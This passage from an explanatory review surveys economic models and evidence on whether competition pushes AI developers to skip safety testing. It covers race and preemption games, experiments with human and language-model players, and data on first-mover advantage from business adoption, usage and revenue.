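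Suppose ρ = 1, *k* = 0.55 and a test catches 85% of faults, with λ, *L* and δ as before. If both firms launch at once, each earns 0.25. A firm that waits while its rival launches earns 0.315, because it enters only if the rival's model proves safe. If neither launches, each earns 0.225, while a firm that launched alone would earn 0.185. Waiting is the best choice whatever the rival does, so both firms test and earn 0.225, less than the 0.25 each would earn if both launched. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the selfish choice is to be careful. If the test catches only 75% of faults, one firm launches and the other waits to see what happens.

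Choi and colleagues use the term "insufficient entry" when too few firms launch early, judged by the firms' profits. This caution benefits outsiders. Let *D* be the total damage if all the models on the market are unsafe. In this example, the expected damage is 0.3*D* if both firms launch immediately and about 0.08*D* if both test first. Choi and colleagues show that if the damage is large enough and the two periods count equally, society is best off when neither firm launches early.

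A larger first-mover advantage makes this waiting less likely, because a firm that waits gives up more of the market. Higher risk makes it more likely, up to a point. When Choi and colleagues set both *L* and δ to 1 and raised λ from one half, the model first produced races to the bottom, then insufficient entry. Above about 0.73, neither distortion occurred, because the risk was high enough that firms would not launch early whether they competed or cooperated.

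### Keeping test results private

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm learns about its rival's AI model only if the rival launches it. It could learn sooner if firms told each other about failed tests. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) examines whether such disclosure would lead to better decisions.

Several firms compete to be the first to invest in a project that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them (corresponding to ρ = 1). The first to invest takes the whole prize (corresponding to *k* = 1) and cannot reverse the investment. While waiting, each firm runs its own test, which may at some point prove that the project is bad.

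If failures stay private, a firm can't tell whether its rivals are still testing or have found a fault and given up. Being ahead is therefore bad news, an effect economists call the *winner's curse*, and the firm tests for longer. If every failure is public, a firm is reassured when its rivals report none, and it invests sooner.

When firms are equal, making failures public lets them learn more from each other's tests, but they cancel out the benefit by investing sooner. For example, suppose there are two firms, the project has an even chance of being good, and investing costs 70% of what a good project pays. If failures are public, the firms invest after half the minimum time they would wait if failures were private. In both cases, about 43% of bad projects go ahead and the firms' expected profits are zero.

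This result weakens the idea that publishing test results must lead to safer launches. Bobtcheff and colleagues add that a planner who worries more about bad investments than the firms do would prefer to keep results private. But privacy only postpones bad investments, so this is a limited argument for secrecy. Firms in their model also can't repair a bad project, but an AI developer that learns of a rival's fault may be able to fix the same fault in its own system.

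Disclosure does affect profits when one firm reveals less than the other. The more secretive firm learns from its rival's failures without giving anything away, so it can delay its investment and make a profit. A rule that makes all firms disclose more can therefore reduce total profits, especially when coming second pays little, but it can raise them when coming second pays well. These results cover only the firms' profits, so they don't settle whether disclosure would protect the public.

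### Withdrawal and equal firms

The model of Choi and colleagues depends most on two assumptions. One is that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing its AI model. Developers can take down a model that runs on their own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but they can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Withdrawing a model also doesn't reverse an attack already carried out with it.

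Lasting harm could discourage rushing if firms pay for it, but would leave rushing just as attractive if other people do. Suppose a firm in the worked example with perfect tests couldn't withdraw an unsafe model and had to pay for the harm again in the second period. At *k* = 0.9, a firm that rushed alone would lose about 0.43 instead of earning 0.44, and both firms would test. If other people bore the continuing harm, the firms' payoffs wouldn't change and both would still rush. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game hold back because a disaster also permanently ends their own profits.

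The other assumption is that the two firms are equal, which makes trust look easier than it is. Suppose *k* = 0.8 and one firm would pay only 2.5 for launching an unsafe model, perhaps because it has less of a reputation to lose. An untested launch then costs that firm just 0.05 in the first period, so it rushes whatever its rival does. The more cautious firm, which would still pay 3, would have tested alongside a rival like itself, but it does better to rush against one that is sure to rush. The less cautious firm earns 0.3775 and the other 0.3025, whereas each would have earned 0.4025 if both had tested.

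## How the number of rivals, the gap between them and what they know change the pressure

In a market with two developers, a careless firm can push a careful one to rush. The real market has more than two, some well ahead of others, and each knows only part of what its rivals are doing. Researchers have modelled these conditions, usually as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. These models treat safety as a level of precaution or a share of the budget, either of which would include pre-release testing.

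### More firms in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger part on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

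The model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The winner gets 1 and the losers get nothing, but if there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 0.5 and nobody gets the prize. The chance of a catastrophe equals the share of the winner's budget that went to speed. Firms discount the future by 5% a year. A firm that spent its whole budget on speed would need 20 years on average to reach AGI, or two years with ten times the budget.

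| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with ten times the budget | Expected value of AGI to each firm, original budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 27% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 8 | 36% | 37% | −0.10 |

The critical number of firms is four. With eight firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But each still wants to win, because the winner's expected payoff is 0.46, compared with −0.18 for a firm that sees a rival win.

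Bigger budgets bring AGI sooner in every row, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI on average, even though its rival may win. A bigger budget brings that gain closer, so a firm has less need to hurry and can put more into safety. With eight, each firm expects to lose on average, and bigger budgets bring that loss closer. A firm can come out ahead only by winning, so it puts a larger share of its budget into speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal at their critical number. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

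The results are less uniform in an older model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0, so at *e* = 1 losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

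If no team knows any capability, even its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly gains the same extra chance of winning however many rivals it has. But it bears the added danger only if it wins, and its chance of winning is 1/*n*. More rivals therefore lower the expected danger to a team from cutting safety, and teams choose *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that value exceeds 1. The table gives the chance of disaster at *e* = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

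| Teams | Capability range (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually add danger, but not when μ is 10 and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to be all weak, because each brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find no such benefit from splitting up an industry, because they divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms. A new AI company with its own investors and ideas fits the first model better, while one that takes chips and researchers from its rivals fits the second.

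### A leader with time to spare and a laggard with none

When all teams know each other's capability, the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. If *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 builds an AI that is safe with probability 0.3. A team that leads by 1 or more takes every precaution, because the second team would have to accept too much danger to overtake it. A lead therefore works like spare time that the leader can use for testing.

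The leading team always wins in that model, so a gamble by the laggard never succeeds. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states in which such a gamble can succeed. Each state's technical knowledge grows at random, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or use a safer or a more powerful version of the technology. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt its rival as well.

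A laggard far behind the leader has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, so it avoids the risk. A laggard closer to the leader may be able to win, but only by cutting corners. If it could accept a rival's victory, it waits, and the danger rises once it has caught up. If it could not, it cuts corners while it is behind, and the leader may take more risks too, partly to move before the laggard does. In that case, the race becomes safer when the laggard catches up.

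For companies, the nearest equivalent of enmity is how little a loser would earn. A developer that is a few months behind but could still sell a good product later resembles the moderate case. A developer has more reason to gamble if its investors would leave unless it came first. Companies also answer to courts and customers in ways that states do not, which should make gambling less attractive to them.

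Fudenberg and Koh are less worried about laggards in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In the equilibrium with restraint, the firm behind develops at full speed while the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival has caught up. The laggard's speed adds no danger because they assume that danger depends only on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research. This assumption fits dangers that only the most capable AI model can create, but it fits misuse less well, since a second-best model with weak safeguards could help an attacker whom the best model would have refused.

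Emery, Park and Trager (2022) vary this assumption in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, the chance of disaster depends on a weighted sum of the winner's and the loser's precautions. Giving the loser more weight makes the race more dangerous because losers tend to be the less capable developers, which take fewer precautions, and because each developer is tempted to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

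### Knowing how far a rival has got

Knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely in every row of the table of teams, apart from a tie at 67%. A team that knows nothing about its strength has to choose a moderate level of risk. Once teams can see one another, a leader with a close rival knows it must cut safety to stay ahead. Such close races are common enough to outweigh the cases in which the leader has time to spare. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, Armstrong and colleagues find that it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

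Emery and colleagues trace much of the danger to the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. They replace it with a chance of winning that rises with the margin, and call the steepness of that rise *decisiveness*. In one common formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10 and almost 100% when it is 100. Armstrong and colleagues' rule is the extreme case, with infinite decisiveness.

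When races are less decisive, cutting corners gives a developer less of an advantage, and developers that can see a clear gap between them invest more in safety. Only those that are nearly level still race hard. Developers that can't see the gap keep taking risks in case the race is close, so making capabilities public is often safer than letting each developer know only its own. The two papers' conclusions about openness differ because they put different values on a slight lead.

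In the patent race described earlier, secrecy also slowed firms down, and the first to stop likewise got the better payoff, however narrowly it won. An AI launch is probably less decisive, because a model that scores slightly higher on tests can still lose customers to one that is cheaper or easier to use.

### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

A developer may know how capable its rival's latest product is but not whether the rival is still racing. This distinction helps explain why *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and Fudenberg and Koh disagree about what happens when a race is very dangerous.

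*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. They do so even under an existential threat, because the prize is a decisive advantage over everyone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, by contrast, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. A firm that pauses still earns from its existing technology, sees what its rival does next and can resume racing. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until deployment, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

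*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) isolates the effect of delayed news. In its model, two firms develop a dangerous technology. Each can stop for good at any time, but the danger doesn't end unless both stop. Once the danger is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

If two rival firms can each see immediately when the other stops, a firm that stops knows that its rival will follow, and the race ends before the technology passes a fixed limit. If the news travels slowly, a firm that stops loses ground to a rival that keeps going. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. But faster news may also make each firm prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

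A firm can thus reassure rivals by being open about its restraint, even where being open about its progress would hurry them. It could also try to slow them by warning of a danger, but they have reason to be suspicious because the firm would gain from their delay. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, considers two AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

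A warning is less persuasive when it comes from a lab that might exaggerate. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real, and that a real danger always produces a warning. If an honest lab would give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no danger, its warning raises the rival's estimate to 69%. If the lab would also exaggerate weak evidence, and so give a false alarm 50% of the time, the same warning raises the estimate to only 18%. A rival that acts only when its estimate reaches 50% would respond to the honest lab and ignore the other.

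The paper finds that a lab can weaken trust in all shared evidence if it discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify them itself. This is a serious limit when one lab is far ahead, because the others may have no model capable enough to reproduce the dangerous behaviour. The paper also describes a trap in which both labs fear losing their place in the race, and so demand such strong evidence before acting that even a compelling warning leads to no joint action.

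### Race games with people

Developers rarely reveal how they chose a launch date, so some researchers have watched people make similar choices in a game. The game is based on evolutionary models by The Anh Han and co-authors, in which players copy strategies that earn more. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) summarises the basic version, in which careful teams pay for precautions and advance at speed 1, while careless teams pay nothing and advance at speed *s*, but may lose everything in a disaster.

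When the final prize is far larger than the earnings along the way, carelessness spreads even though the teams would be better off together if they were careful, provided the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). At *s* = 1.5, that is between 33% and 78%. Below this range the teams gain from speed, and above it caution spreads without any rules. Cimpeanu and colleagues found less carelessness when a few teams had many rivals and most had few. Giving every team the same small number of rivals made almost no difference.

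Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put pairs of people in a similar race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Safe earned 1.0 point against a Safe opponent and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while Unsafe earned 2.4 and 2.0. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

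The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The loser kept the points from each round and faced no setback.

People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. The experiment's planned comparison showed no difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players responded mainly to their opponents. When the two players were level, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen it.

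The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those who were behind chose Unsafe slightly less often.

The scoring also makes it hard to tell whether players choose Unsafe out of fear or because it earns more points. A player who expects to lose gains 1.4 points a round by choosing Unsafe and runs no risk of a setback, so even a player with no fear has a reason to choose it. The prize is also so large that a single Unsafe move can raise a player's expected score even when the maximum risk is 90%. In a nine-round race where both players always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that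 player's expected total rises to about 99, because the move wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. The preemption experiment in Santa Cruz, which had solo rounds, is better evidence on that point. The newer study adds evidence that people often respond to a rival's haste by rushing too, which is how the assurance game predicts a race could spread between developers. It cannot show how often companies would do so, because the players had no customers or regulators, could not talk to each other, and harmed nobody outside the game.

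### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game and compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human study. The table shows how often people and six of the models chose Unsafe over the first five rounds. The rate for the seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, was between those of the other two Gemini models.

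| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Similar averages can come from different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but, unlike people, hardly responded to its opponent's last move. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

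The researchers also ran 180 races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals grew. This is weak evidence against the theories about the number of firms, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.

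It is also unclear how well language models understand such a game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but got expected payoffs right only 17% of the time. The seven models compared with people did not take that test and may have understood the game better.

The results changed easily with the prompt, which is a greater obstacle to drawing conclusions about companies. In the models tested this way, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. The rates in the table therefore describe particular models under particular instructions, and would apply directly to launch dates only if a company let such a model choose them.

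## What being first is worth

The pressure to launch early depends on the leader's share, *k*, but nobody has directly measured *k* for AI launches. A clean measurement would need two equally good models, one released earlier for reasons unrelated to its quality. Such pairs are hard to find, so any estimate has to rely on how pioneers fared in older industries and how AI companies' customers behave.

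### What pioneers earned in other industries

Much of the older evidence comes from PIMS, a database in which managers described their own businesses. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) brings together several studies that used it. The table gives the average market shares of pioneers and early followers, and the *k* those shares would imply if the market had only two firms.

| Type of business | Pioneer's share | Early follower's share | Implied *k* |
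|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 29% | 17% | 0.63 |
| Industrial goods | 29% | 21% | 0.58 |
| Industrial goods, concentrated industries | 33% | 26% | 0.56 |
| Start-ups | 24% | 10% | 0.71 |

In another database, ASSESSOR, the second firm to enter a market won 71% as much share as the pioneer, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.58.

Both databases leave out pioneers that failed. To include them, Golder and Tellis searched hundreds of old articles and books for the first firm to sell each of 36 types of product. They found that 47% of these pioneers had failed, meaning the original brand had left the market. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting failures as zero, and only 11% still led their markets. The survivors averaged 19%, so failures account for about half of the gap between 10% and the roughly 30% in the databases.

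Faulty memories probably explain much of the rest, since a successful firm that entered a market early can easily come to believe that it was first. In PIMS, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market. About 30 firms were already making office copiers when Xerox entered in 1959, yet many people think of Xerox as the first.

Early entrants may also be better firms. When Robinson and Fornell controlled for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors in their 1985 study of PIMS, the apparent benefit of being a pioneer disappeared. That adjustment may go too far, because an early start can help a firm improve its product. A similar adjustment to the ASSESSOR figures reduced the penalty for entering late by only about a fifth.

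The 47% failure rate for pioneers is also hard to interpret, because Golder and Tellis did not calculate one for ordinary followers. They compared pioneers with "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, and only 8% of them failed. But firms had to have already succeeded to count as early leaders, so they were bound to fail less often than typical followers.

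Medicines may reward pioneers more reliably. Golder and Tellis cite a 1977 study by Bond and Lean, which found that the pioneers in two prescription drug markets kept an advantage in market share for a long time. Two markets are a small sample, but the result is plausible. Buyers who know that the first product works have little reason to risk an untried one, especially a medicine, where the stakes are high.

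Pioneers do worse where technology improves quickly. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* compares 36 product categories and finds that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use better technology. They also did worse where buyers cared more about quality. In *Late Mover Advantage*, Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) cite Gillette, which overtook Star, the pioneer of safety razors, by continuing to innovate. AI models improve within months and buyers compare their quality closely, so the values of *k* in the table are probably too high for a single AI launch.

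### Where an advantage in AI could come from

Golder and Tellis, in their survey of theories, credit Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) with identifying two sources of advantage, staying ahead in technology and securing scarce assets before rivals can. They also list switching costs, the money and trouble it takes to change suppliers. Lieberman and Montgomery also describe what can work against a first mover: rivals can copy it easily, technology and customers' needs can shift, and established firms can be reluctant to change.

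Choi and colleagues take *k* as given in their model of testing and rushing, but they offer three reasons to expect a first-mover advantage in AI. Users' prompts and corrections may help a developer improve its model, and a better model attracts more users. AI models may speed up research on their successors. Customers may find it hard to leave a system that has learned their habits or become part of their work. All three claims are plausible, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

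### How easily business customers move

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks how many of its American business customers pay each AI company. The table combines figures from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) and *Anthropic's breakout month*, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), and a Taiwanese news report, 方's *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (2026).

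| Month | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| July 2026 | 39.7% | 43.5% |

OpenAI's early start did not keep Anthropic out. Anthropic's business adoption rate was below 1% in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. Сизов's *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (2026) gives Ramp's May figures as 41% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI. Both are almost seven points above April's, which suggests that Ramp changed how it counts, so the gap between the companies is more reliable than either figure. Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 companies, but they lean towards technology firms and miss large companies that manage their expenses with other providers.

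Customer counts also don't show how much each customer buys. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of the tokens (small pieces of text) that businesses bought and 23% of spending, according to 方. Anthropic's Fable 5 accounted for 6% of tokens but 11.4% of spending. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, blamed Fable 5's disappointing uptake on its price and on rules about storing customer data, Сизов reports. Customers weighed those terms and did not buy the model merely because it was new.

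Most of Anthropic's early growth did not come from businesses leaving OpenAI. In January 2026, 79% of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI, and about 4% of each company's customers cancelled per month. Going by Ramp's figures for that month, about 41% of the businesses paying either company paid both. By spring this had risen to 52%, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). A business that already pays both suppliers can move work between them without signing a new contract. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between coding models as minimal.

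The cancellation rate is less encouraging for latecomers. If 4% of customers left every month, about 61% would remain after a year, even though the technical barriers to switching are low. That is a fairly loyal customer base for an industry in which models become outdated within months.

### What happens when a new model comes out

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used OpenRouter's public data to study three model launches between January and April 2025. Use of each new model rose quickly and then settled within a few weeks.

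A developer that launches first therefore wins users quickly, but a follower can too. *k* depends on where the users come from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, while rival models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious loss. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to attract mainly new usage. Neither developer took many customers from its rivals, so a rival that had waited a few more weeks would probably have lost little.

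These comparisons are only suggestive. Other events may have affected demand in the same weeks, and developers may have joined OpenRouter to use a new model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to December 2025 and found the same pattern for more launches. Claude 4 Sonnet mostly replaced Claude 3.7, while xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 was very popular but did not immediately draw usage away from other models.

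Customers do not always switch when another developer offers a better deal. In Fradkin's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini cost less ($1.25 per million input tokens, against $3 for Claude) and scored higher on a coding benchmark (72.9%, against 60.4%). Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, or it may have benefited from its brand or from coding tools that worked especially well with it. Any of these advantages could protect Anthropic's sales whether or not it launched first, and they would also protect a developer that was late with its next model.

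The four popular apps that Fradkin examined all used several models. But Demirer and colleagues found that in mid-2025, just over half of the companies on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work. Companies often seem to use a second model as an experiment. However, nearly all of the widely used models on Azure at that time came from OpenAI, so these data are weak evidence of how readily companies divide their work between rival developers.

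OpenRouter data probably overstate how readily customers switch models, because the service exists to make switching easy. Measurement is also difficult because, as Lisk (2026) notes, the price of an individual model in this kind of marketplace barely changes, so economists have few chances to see how many customers would switch in response to a price cut.

### User data, tools and brand

User data does not seem to have given OpenAI a decisive advantage. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 gave the company an early lead in users, whose prompts and corrections could have kept its models ahead. But in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both overtook OpenAI's best model on a combined index of benchmarks. *Contested Ground (2025)*, a paper from an economic consultancy, concludes that generative AI seems to largely lack the strong feedback from user data seen in search and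 social media.

User data still has value. Choi and colleagues cite the Portuguese competition authority, which argues that rare requests are especially useful because developers can't easily foresee them. OpenAI might have fallen behind sooner without such data. But a few weeks of extra data from one launch are a small part of what a large developer collects over the years, so this advantage should matter more when the lead is long.

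Developer tools could tie customers to a supplier more tightly, because a company that has written its instructions, tests and internal software around one model has to recheck them all before switching. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept substantial demand even after Claude 4 Sonnet came out, which is consistent with switching being difficult. But programmers, who use these tools most, also changed models quickly. The lead in programming on OpenRouter passed from each Claude model to the next soon after the new one's release, and then to Grok Code Fast 1, whose developer had not led before.

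Switching may become harder. Choi and colleagues expect personal AI agents to learn their users' preferences and routines, which a user would lose by moving to a rival. The OpenRouter data mostly concern software that sends text to a model and receives text back, so they are weak evidence of how loyal people will be to an agent that has managed their affairs for a year.

Brand probably matters most among ordinary consumers who open ChatGPT on their phones, but its effect is hardest to judge there because neither OpenRouter nor Ramp covers them. Many of these consumers have no technical reason to compare models, and the first chatbot they tried may have shaped what they expect from one. If OpenAI has a lasting first-mover advantage, it most likely comes from them and would not show up in data on businesses.

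Well-known American suppliers seem to have some protection from cheaper rivals among business customers. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of customers at OpenAI or Anthropic to cheap Chinese models. Brand could explain this, but so could trust, better service, or abilities that the benchmarks do not measure.

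### Investors and scarce computing power

An early launch may also impress investors. Axios describes business adoption as a key measure for investors as OpenAI and Anthropic head towards stock-market listings. A developer that raises money more cheaply can buy more computing power, which is the nearest equivalent in AI to Lieberman and Montgomery's scarce assets. An early launch would then be worth more than the sales it adds.

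None of the studies discussed here measures how much investors pay for being first, as opposed to growing fast or having a good model. Anthropic's rise shows that a later entrant can win investors' attention. A shortage of computing power can reduce the value of a lead, because a developer that can't serve more customers gains little by attracting them early. Fradkin suggests that limited capacity may stop any one supplier from capturing the market, and VentureBeat lists it among the threats to Anthropic's position.

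### How long leads have lasted

Leads on benchmarks have become shorter. Demirer and colleagues tracked which model scored highest on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. From about April 2024, the leader changed more often, usually after smaller improvements.

Leads in usage were also short. In 2025, the most popular model on OpenRouter typically kept its place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of usage that month, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. Among developers, Anthropic's share reached 50% early in the year, Google's rose just above 40% by the middle, and xAI took the lead later.

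In 2026, the best evidence comes from customers. According to Сизов, Anthropic passed OpenAI among Ramp's customers in April, but by August OpenAI was growing faster. Сизов concludes that businesses switch back and forth as each developer releases new models.

Even a short lead can be valuable. Suppose a new model would stay on top for four months, and its developer launches it three weeks early. If the rival's next model arrives on the same date either way, the early launch adds about a sixth to the model's time on top. The developer gains the extra sales from those weeks even if it keeps no customers afterwards. *k* excludes these sales because it measures only what the leader keeps after the follower enters, so the developer has some reason to hurry even if *k* is one half.

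### Revenue as a check

OpenAI opened the market for chatbots, and Anthropic followed. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported $10 billion for OpenAI, almost three times its revenue a year earlier. OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue therefore fell from roughly 70% to 37% in one year.

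OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently, which makes OpenAI look smaller. Axios reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion by its usual method, and that the widely quoted figure of $70 billion counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. With the same adjustment, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would be about $14 billion and its share 45%, so the pioneer would still be behind Anthropic.

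This comparison can't give a value for *k*, because the two companies sell different products to different customers. It does show that being first with a chatbot didn't guarantee OpenAI a lasting lead in revenue, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have done even worse had it launched second.

Anthropic may also have gained from being early in programming, which accounted for nearly half of recent usage on OpenRouter in late 2025. Its models had led that field for much of the year. If that lead contributed to its later revenue, being early in a new and fast-growing use of AI can be worth a great deal, even as an older lead in chatbots loses value.

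### First by weeks, first in a category and first to automate research

A developer that launches a new chatbot model three weeks before its rival is in quite a different position from OpenAI in 2022, because both firms already have customers and buyers know roughly what to expect. Most of the evidence on switching and new launches concerns this situation, and it suggests that launching first gives a small advantage.

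A company gains more by opening a new category. Okta, which sells software for managing employees' logins, credits GitHub Copilot's early lead among coding assistants to its launch in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But Okta also counts three successive kinds of generative AI product in four years, each of which changed how suppliers won market share, so a lead in one kind may not carry over to the next. In the 16 post-war product categories that Golder and Tellis examined, the typical pioneer led for five years. By the third quarter of 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue.

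Entering a market early still seems better than entering late. In the PIMS studies, early followers mostly had about 60% to 80% of the pioneers' market share, while late entrants had about 40% to 60%. The same may be true of AI. A headline in The Information, *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, suggests that newer start-ups have won little of the market. But a developer already among the leading few doesn't risk becoming a late entrant by testing for another month.

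AI that automates research could make a lead much more valuable. Choi and colleagues cite Korinek and Vipra, who argue that a developer with better internal models will build the next generation faster and may pull further ahead each time. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and its better models make its research 20% faster than its rival's. After a year, its lead would be 5.4 months. If its speed advantage also grew with its lead, the rival might never catch up.

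Sales data can't test this argument, because the advantage would come from using a model inside the company. A developer can use a new model for research while still testing it for public release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Releasing the model might even shrink the lead by letting rivals use it too. Fear of losing such a race should therefore put the most pressure on checks made before internal use, such as those for which Anthropic held back its early version for 24 hours. That fear affects the public launch less directly, because revenue from the launch pays for more computing power.

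### A plausible range for *k*

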